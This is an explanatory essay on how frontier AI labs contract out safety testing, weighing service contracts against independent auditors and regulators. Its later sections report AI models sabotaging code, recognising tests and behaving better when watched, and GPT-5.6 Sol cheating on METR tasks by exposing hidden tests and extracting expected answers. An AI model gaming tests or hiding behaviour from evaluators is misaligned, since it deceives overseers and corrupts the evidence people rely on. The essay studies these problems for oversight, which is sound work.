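An outsourcing lawyer would want access and reporting agreed before anyone started work. Supporters can reply that nobody knows how to write a detailed specification for a job that hardly anyone has done, and that waiting would be worse. That reply is reasonable for a pilot but less convincing for a five-year programme, because the two companies will later settle between themselves whatever the contract leaves open, and Anthropic controls the access.

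Anthropic and Accenture also plan to work with other evaluators and developers, according to Reuters. By 15 October Anthropic was working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If other labs hire Accenture, it can spread the cost of its specialists across more clients, and it would have less to lose by annoying Anthropic.

### Drug companies pay for their own trials

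Medicine offers a precedent for a company paying for tests of its own dangerous product. The company behind a drug trial, called the sponsor, often hires a contract research organisation to run the trial, even though the sponsor wants the drug to succeed and may lose a lot of money if it doesn't. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a contract research organisation as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the trial.

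Drug companies once used contract research organizations (CROs) mainly to recruit investigators and monitor trial sites, but now tend to outsource almost the whole trial, as the lawyer Elaine Tseng explained in FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*. They therefore buy most of the evidence on which a decision about their product will rest, rather than just supplementing their own work.

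Under the US rule 21 CFR 312.52, reproduced in LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a contractor, but must do so in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some, the document must describe each one, and any obligation it doesn't cover stays with the sponsor. The contractor must follow the regulations that apply to the obligations it takes on, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take the same action against a contractor for failures as it could against the sponsor.

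Under the drug rule, the sponsor keeps any duty the contract leaves out. If a sponsor hires a firm to recruit patients and monitor hospitals, and the agreement doesn't mention reporting new side effects to the FDA, the sponsor still has to report them. In the payables example, by contrast, nobody had to phone the small suppliers because the contract left that out.

AI labs could adopt this rule now. Suppose an agreement for biological testing doesn't specify who warns the government if a model turns out to be dangerous. Under a similar clause, any such duty the lab already had would stay with the lab. Anthropic has said in an announcement that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, but an announcement doesn't bind a company the way a regulation does.

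The precedent is also weaker because the FDA oversees the whole arrangement. Before a trial starts, the sponsor files an application with the agency. FDA rules require the application to name the contract research organisation, identify the study and list the duties transferred. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, also require the sponsor to make sure the trial follows the plan it filed, tell the FDA promptly about significant new risks, and keep records that FDA inspectors may examine. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

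A contract research organisation doesn't have to persuade the public that it is independent, because the FDA checks the evidence it produces and has the legal power to reject it. Without that check, the organisation would just be a firm testing a product for the company that wants to sell it.

Frontier AI has no close equivalent to the drug regulators who inspect testers' records, though the audits Illinois requires from 2028 might make someone responsible for doing so. Until then, the drug industry is good evidence that a company can buy competent testing of its own product, but weak evidence that outsiders should trust the results when no regulator checks them.

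### Work that suits a service contract

The service model works best when the lab can describe the job in advance and tell afterwards whether the provider did it properly. Several parts of safety testing meet both conditions reasonably well.

| Task | What the contract can fix | How the lab can check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed test suite | Prompts, model settings, number of attempts, scoring rules and deadline | Score a random sample again |
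| Repeating one of the lab's own tests | Model version and original procedure | Compare both sets of results and investigate any differences |
| Building a specialist test | Subject, format and ownership | Ask a second expert to review the questions |
| Supplying vetted red-teamers | Qualifications, security checks, hours and access | Read the records of their attacks |
| Retesting a repaired safeguard | The original attack and a set of variations | Repeat some of the attacks |

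Running a fixed test suite is the kind of safety testing most like processing invoices. Suppose a provider asks a model 500 questions ten times each, because its answers can vary, and scores the 5,000 answers. The lab then rescores 250 of them, picked at random. If the provider had scored 4% of the answers wrongly, the sample would contain ten mistakes on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in ten thousand. The lab can therefore catch a careless provider cheaply. It can also replace the provider fairly easily, because the lab owns the questions and scoring rules.

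Repeating an existing test is almost as simple, provided the lab supplies nearly the same model and a full account of how it ran the test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this is often difficult, because the account has to include details as small as exact prompts. Retesting a repaired safeguard is usually easier to arrange, because the lab knows which attack worked before and wants to know whether it still does. The provider should also try variations, since a filter may block one wording of a request and miss another.

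A lab buying red-teaming can specify the testers and their hours but not what they will find. The Forum notes that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even experts may miss a new kind of attack. It therefore makes sense for the lab to pay for qualified people's time. Paying for each reported failure would encourage testers to submit many trivial ones. An outsourcing firm is well suited to handling the administration, such as checking backgrounds, arranging secure equipment and replacing testers who drop out.

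Open-ended investigations fit the outsourcing model badly, because their purpose is to find problems that the lab didn't think to ask about. Checking whether a lab keeps its promises fits even worse. If Anthropic wrote a detailed statement of work for that part of Accenture's job, it would be deciding how closely Accenture may inspect it.

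## The case for independent auditors or public examiners instead

Critics of the service model agree that a lab shouldn't decide how closely outsiders may inspect it. Some would still let labs hire private firms, as long as someone else sets the terms. Others want examiners whose powers come from the law, because a lab can end a contract or decline to renew it.

### Private auditors on standard terms

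*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed plan for private auditors. The auditors would verify a lab's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Like financial auditors, they would see confidential information and publish conclusions that other people could rely on. More than 40 people wrote the paper, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if labs adopted the plan.

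The auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods, and they could change the scope when they found something unexpected. For example, an auditor testing a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons might notice that any employee can switch it off without leaving a record. Under the plan, the auditor could look into this without the lab's agreement, which a strict statement of work would require.

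Standard terms of engagement would also stop a lab from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Without them, a lab could ask three firms how each would treat a borderline result, then hire the one with the most favorable answer. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between a lab and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The lab could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

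Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that was lenient with one lab would then risk losing all its other clients.

The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the lab tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the lab's word and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out deception by the lab about anything important. Brundage and colleagues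 would begin with AAL-1 for every frontier developer and soon move the leading companies up to AAL-2. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

A lab might claim, for example, that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the lab's description of the monitoring system and test a sample. An AAL-2 auditor might also read internal logs and interview the people who respond to alerts. An AAL-4 auditor would need to confirm that no agents were running on computers the lab hadn't disclosed, which would require trustworthy records of how the lab used all its computing power.

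Evaluations that sound alike can therefore differ a lot in how much evidence they provide. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days of API access to run a few tests of its own. METR disclosed all this, but someone who read only that it had evaluated the model might assume a much deeper inspection. A published assurance level would help prevent that mistake.

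Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If an auditor approved a lab's controls on the assumption that its agents had no internet access, the approval would end on the day the lab connected them.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several legislators prefer a model in which the state licenses the auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes this model, in which the government sets safety outcomes and independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* connects the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". Supporters of the model argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and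 that fixed rules will fall behind the technology. The AI Frontiers article objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers, so licensing wouldn't remove the verifiers' incentive to be lenient.

Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to make narrow claims. Each finding would apply only within an "evaluation boundary" that records the version of the system, its permitted uses, the people it affects and whatever the verifier couldn't examine, so it wouldn't carry over to a new version or a different setting. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need independent verification. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need checking, so verifiers couldn't expand their own remit.

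Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of one component can miss risks elsewhere. The narrow approach suits an employer deciding whether to buy a screening tool, but it is less suited to the dangers that have recently worried people about frontier labs. For example, a verifier's approval of a finished OpenAI product would have revealed little about the internal agents that broke into Hugging Face.

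Kalkar and colleagues also propose that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding. A client that has paid for an answer under a service contract may regard this as a failure to deliver, but it is sometimes the only honest answer a verifier can give. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A rule requiring a pass or a fail would have hidden that uncertainty. If verifiers also gave labs the benefit of the doubt under such a rule, a lab could improve its chances of passing by withholding records.

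### Why Gyges thinks METR can't check Anthropic

A lab could accept all these terms voluntarily and later change its mind. Gyges raised this problem in an article on 16 September 2026, shortly after Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. The article argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges considers METR's lack of independence the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects to METR's financial links with labs and their investors, and points out that METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

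Gyges treats authority as the least important objection, but it applies most widely. Anthropic could answer the other two by choosing a larger firm whose staff had fewer friends at the company. Accenture is larger, but it will also work inside Anthropic with Anthropic's permission, and its staff will know that Anthropic can withdraw that permission.

A contract could make that harder. Gyges acknowledges that Anthropic could have given a real auditor enforceable powers by agreement. Such a contract might run for three years, require the lab to pay heavily for ending it early, and let the evaluator tell the public why it left. But the two parties can normally agree to change their contract. If Anthropic offered an evaluator more work in return for weaker powers, the people relying on the evaluator would have no say in the change.

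METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence against Gyges's view of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is one disagreement, and METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, so it doesn't settle how METR would behave if it thought a release should stop. METR also could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information for others to act on.

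METR said in an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots.

The danger is that other people will treat an evaluation as more than it is. Keller Scholl warned of this in the title of a July 2026 article, *Don't Let Independent AI Audits Provide a False Sense of Safety*. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by the evaluator Apollo Research, lists false confidence among the limits of audits, along with "safety washing", or using an audit to make a company look safer than it is. If an embedded team examines one of a lab's ten major risks and legislators conclude that the lab is being watched, the public could be less protected than if it had known there was no oversight.

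### What a bank examiner can do

Amodei compares outside evaluators to resident bank supervisors. Both work among a company's employees and see problems before the public does. Charnock and colleagues also cite bank examination as a precedent, along with on-site inspection of nuclear plants and meat producers. But bank examiners have legal powers that the evaluators lack.

Under section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, an examiner may investigate all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The examiner reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. Lying to an examiner can be a crime, but sending someone to prison takes a prosecutor and a court, so Gyges exaggerates in writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison.

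| Situation | Examiner at a national bank | Evaluator whom a lab has invited |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to keep a document private | The examiner can demand it by law | The evaluator can ask for it and rely on any access the contract promises |
| An executive's account seems incomplete | The examiner can question the executive under oath | The evaluator can ask again or report the doubt |
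| A practice looks dangerous | The agency can order the bank to stop | The evaluator can advise the lab to stop |
| The company wants the outsider to leave | The bank can't end the examination | The lab can end the arrangement, perhaps at a cost |
| The public wants to know the findings | The examiner's report is normally confidential | The evaluator may publish a report, perhaps with redactions |

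An invited evaluator's only advantage over a bank examiner is that it can tell the public what it finds. Bank supervision can work in private because an agency reads the examiner's report and can act on it. Without such an agency, much of the pressure on a lab has to come from customers, journalists and legislators, who need published findings to act on. A lab that offered bank-style secrecy without a regulator would limit this public pressure without putting official enforcement in its place.

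Charnock and colleagues suggest some intermediate steps. A lab would have to explain any refusal to share information, and evaluators could take unresolved concerns to its board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a last resort, they could take particularly serious concerns to a government body. These steps would make a warning harder to ignore, although the last would work only if the government body had the power to act.

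An industry regulator is another possibility. Gyges argues that societies mostly reserve self-regulation for entertainment, such as film ratings. Finance is an exception, since the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, regulates US brokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. FINRA can discipline brokers effectively because they can't resign and carry on trading with the public. An AI body with voluntary membership would lack this power, because a lab could leave and keep operating.

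### What laws and official commitments require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. The law applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and, from 1 January 2028, requires them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor must have shown competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law, according to The Korea Times (2026).

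Illinois also requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own standards. A developer that promised one week of red-teaming and did it could therefore pass, while another could fail for doing only three of the four weeks it had promised.

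Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares this with US securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison is a little generous, because listed companies prepare their accounts under rules they didn't write. Still, unlike a voluntary contract, the law requires a lab to have an auditor, though the lab may be able to replace the one it has.

California has focused on regulating the auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, organisations can apply to a state agency to be designated as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits after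 that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a covered audit is an assessment of controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. Voluntary red-teaming would probably fall outside that definition.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators test the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditor checks the developer's compliance, and neither decides whether the developer may release the model.

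The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set.

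People who sell audits have noticed that the Accord settles little about auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai has a commercial interest, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. A working auditor makes the related argument, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but the concern about undercutting is reasonable, because a client that needs an auditor by New Year's Eve and faces no quality standard has every reason to accept a quick, cheap audit.

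Congress is considering a stricter system under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess large developers every six months. Connecticut has already created a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. This legal benefit gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes a lenient certificate valuable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

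### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the closest existing equivalents to public examiners for AI. They don't depend on labs' fees, and governments can give them access to classified knowledge, which helps in judging whether a model could assist with a weapon. CAISI's search for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agents shows that a public body can do detailed technical work.

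However, the institutes have mostly tested models by agreement with the labs, so they have faced some of the same limits as private evaluators. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an early survey of the field, Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that apparently included the UK institute. The testers received versions that had already had safety training, and they couldn't train the models further. Their tests were therefore weak evidence of what the models could do if someone removed that safety training.

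Governments can exert much more power when they choose to. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, recounts how the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous, and said that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence.

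METR could explain why it disagreed with Anthropic's warning threshold, but it couldn't require Anthropic to respond. A public examiner would need both legal powers and a duty to give reasons. Without those reasons, outsiders couldn't tell a justified order from a mistaken or political one.

### Replies from the service side

The most practical objection to independent auditors is that too few people are qualified. NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the Illinois bill partly because it thought the auditing profession couldn't meet the law's demands. Its members have an interest in lighter regulation, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, also says the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Accounting firms know how to check records and controls, but few accountants could tell whether a model was hiding an ability during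 a test. Those who could have often worked at labs or know people there.

Strict independence rules would shrink the already small pool of auditors. If everyone with a friend at a frontier lab had to withdraw, as Gyges's accounting standard might require, some audits would have no competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract or form consortia. For example, an accounting firm could run the audit, supervise technical tests by specialists from METR, and sign the report.

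A legal requirement for audits may also produce more auditors. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue in Fortune (2026) that it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers to it. A firm is more likely to train 50 people for audits that the law requires every six months than for a pilot that a lab might not repeat. The shortage of auditors is therefore a good reason to phase in the requirement, but not to leave audits voluntary indefinitely.

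Speed is a stronger argument for contracts. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture within weeks of Amodei's pledge, while the first Illinois audits won't begin until 2028 and California's register may not open until 2029. Labs will probably release several generations of models before then. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. A statute that prescribed today's tests in detail could be obsolete before it took effect.

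Legislators can give auditors the right to see internal documents, interview staff and report serious dangers, while leaving the choice of tests to people who can update it. The right to interview staff, for example, doesn't become obsolete when a lab trains a new model.

Defenders of contracts can also point out that independent auditors and public examiners fail. In February 2023 the accounting firm KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion, and the bank collapsed two weeks later. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had the legal powers that Gyges wants for AI, and they noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review that April found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, and that supervisors hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems quickly.

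The case shows that neither a statutory audit nor legal authority guarantees that anyone will act in time. It doesn't show that a private contract would have worked better, because a contractor working for the bank could have given the same warnings with even less power to make the bank act on them. The Federal Reserve also published an account of its own mistakes within two months, which a lab and its contractor would have no general duty to do.

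## Whether a safety test can be held to a service level

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors noticed many of the bank's weaknesses, but an evaluator may miss a model's worst behaviour, and the lab that hired it may never find out. Companies that outsource routine work guard against poor performance by setting service levels. A lab can do the same only if someone can tell a good safety test from a bad one.

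### Why service levels work for invoices

Suppliers complain about mistakes with invoices, so the client soon learns of them and can check who is right without knowing how the clerk works. Both sides can use the same records to calculate the share of invoices paid within five days and any service credit owed. In Indiana v. IBM, the courts disagreed about whether late applications justified ending the contract, but not about whether IBM had missed its targets.

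Suppose an evaluator reports that it looked for signs that a model would sabotage its developer's code and found none. The report could read the same whether the evaluator searched for a month or an afternoon, and no third party will complain if the search was poor. The lab may learn of a missed danger only after the model has done damage, and even then it would have trouble showing that a competent tester would have caught the problem.

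If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the lab can easily check the result by running the prompt again. A report that the tester found nothing is harder to check, and it is also the report a lab would most like to receive.

### Work the buyer can't judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a good that people inspect before buying, and wine as one they judge by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added "credence goods", whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repairs are the usual example, because the owner of a car that runs again can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

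A dishonest mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he didn't do. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) examine two protections against this. Verifiability means the customer can check what the mechanic did, for example by asking for the old part. Liability means the mechanic must answer for an inadequate repair. In their model, either protection can keep experts honest, provided customers are alike and it makes sense for the same expert to diagnose and fix the problem.

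A lab can use logs to check that an evaluator ran the 30,000 trials it charged for, but not that those were the right trials to run. Holding the evaluator liable is harder, because someone would have to establish later what a competent evaluator should have found.

The problem is also worse in safety testing than in car repair, for two reasons. The mechanic in the theory knows what the car needs, so the only difficulty is getting him to be honest, but even an honest evaluator may not know whether it has missed something. The car's owner also wants the car to work, while a lab with a launch date may be happy with a shallow test.

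Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Buyers who understand the service are apparently harder to fool. A lab is like a doctor who needs treatment, since it understands its models and is unlikely to pay for tests it doesn't need. People outside the lab who rely on the evaluator's report are like ordinary patients, and they aren't parties to the contract.

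### What a bonus does to the rest of the work

A lab could respond by paying for whatever it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can make things worse. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Similarly, a factory that pays workers for each item they make may get more items of lower quality, or worn-out machines.

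In a simple version of their model, a worker receives

pay = β + αx,

where β is a fixed wage, x is the measured output and α is the bonus for each unit of it. The worker's effort costs the same whichever task it goes to. Suppose x is the number of test batches an evaluator completes, the bonus is $100 a batch, and a tester can complete one batch an hour. An hour spent puzzling over a strange transcript then costs the firm $100 in lost bonus, though that hour might have been the most useful of the week. Raising the bonus makes the puzzling more expensive.

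Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract may pay a fixed wage, even when the employer has good measures of some of the work and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Their conclusion depends on workers being willing to make a reasonable effort without a bonus. That seems plausible for researchers who chose the job because they worry about dangerous models, but it's less obvious for a large firm whose managers have a profit target.

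They also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with stronger incentives for the first. A lab could follow this advice by hiring one provider to run fixed test suites, with service credits for late or inaccurate work, and paying another a fixed fee to investigate whatever looks odd.

A fixed fee instead tempts the provider to cut spending, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies this problem in private prisons. A contract can specify the number of cells but not everything that makes a prison safe, so a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards without breaking the contract.

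Let e be the effort, measured in money, that the contractor puts into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e) and reduces quality by an amount worth b(e). The contractor chooses e to maximise

c(e) − e,

while society would prefer it to maximise

c(e) − b(e) − e.

Since the contractor ignores b(e), it cuts costs too much. For example, an evaluator might replace an experienced transcript reader, who costs $60,000 per project, with software that costs $10,000. If the contract says only that the provider will "review all transcripts", the software satisfies the contract.

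Hart and colleagues also make a case for contracting, since private contractors have stronger incentives than public employees to improve quality, and competition usually strengthens that case. But two of the model's assumptions are too favorable to contracting when applied to safety testing. Its basic version assumes that the harm from a cut never exceeds the money it saves, whereas the harm from one missed danger could easily exceed a reader's salary. It also assumes that the buyer can see quality, even if it couldn't prove it in court. A government that sees a badly run prison can at least decline to renew the contract, but a lab may not know that its evaluator has become worse.

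Their alternative to contracting is for the buyer to do the work itself, which would defeat the purpose of hiring an outsider.

### Looking for a one-in-10,000 behaviour

Some arithmetic shows how little a clean report may reveal about the evaluator. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, at random. If each trial is independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n trials is

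1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance of seeing the behaviour | What a clean result supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | The rate is below about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 26% | The rate is below about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | The rate is below about 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a model shows the behaviour being tested for about once in 10,000 requests, which is about 100 times a day if it handles a million requests daily. A careless evaluator runs 300 trials and a careful one runs 3,000. About 72% of the time, both will report that they found nothing. If the lab judges them by their findings, it will usually see no difference and may well choose the cheaper one.

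A contract can partly fix this by specifying the number of trials and requiring the evaluator to report which failure rates a clean result makes unlikely. "No failures in 3,000 trials, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000" is far more useful than "no failures found". But that conclusion is only correct if the trials resemble real use, and they may not, for two reasons.

The first is that attackers search for failures. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime tries different wordings until one works and then uses it again, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use can become routine for them. Good evaluators search too. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained some models to sabotage Anthropic. In ordinary customers' coding work, some of these models committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time, yet an automated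 auditor still constructed situations that exposed them. A skilled tester might therefore learn more from 300 well-chosen trials than a careless one would from 30,000 random ones, but a service level that counted trials would rate the careless tester higher.

### Models that recognise the test

The other reason is evaluation awareness, and extra trials may not help much with it. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does. The one-in-10,000 behaviour will then appear only once in 100,000 trials on average. An evaluator who runs 30,000 trials has a 26% chance of seeing it instead of 95%, and would have no chance if the model recognised every test.

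Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can make the distinction when asked, which is different from how often they consider it unprompted.

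Test awareness seems to be rising in newer models. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for the previous generation, according to 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). The same article reports that a DeepSeek model showed awareness 77–95% of the time when the safety dilemma was obvious, and 25–67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research. More realistic tests therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it.

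It's much less clear how far suspicion changes what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one scenario, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

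In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An evaluator therefore can't simply assume that models behave better in tests and lower the scores to compensate.

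Anthropic's own measurements don't settle the matter. Using interpretability tools, the company linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said almost nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

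Researchers have had some success counteracting the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An evaluator that can only send prompts through an API can't do this, however good its staff are.

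### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing number

METR (2026) ran into another problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had fairly good access. OpenAI gave it the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied instructions for setting up its coding tools and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

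But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. On one, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
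|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers the tasks reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion about risk on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks, and that it wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. This may well be right, but it rests on evidence other than the test METR set out to run.

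Under an ordinary service contract that asked for a time-horizon estimate by the end of June, METR could have met every term by applying its standard method and delivering "11.3 hours", even though that number turned out to be unreliable. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold over the result. A commercial provider might feel more pressure to deliver a number.

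### What a provider owes when it can't measure

When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. A critic complains in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* that this conclusion was treated as a procedural footnote when it should have raised alarm.

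The complaint is reasonable. "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" is true, but anyone who read only that sentence would think the model had passed. A provider that can't measure something should say so at the top of its report, explain what it tried and what went wrong, and give the results under each defensible way of scoring them, as METR did. It should also say what it would need in order to try again. If it has done all that competently, the lab should pay it in full.

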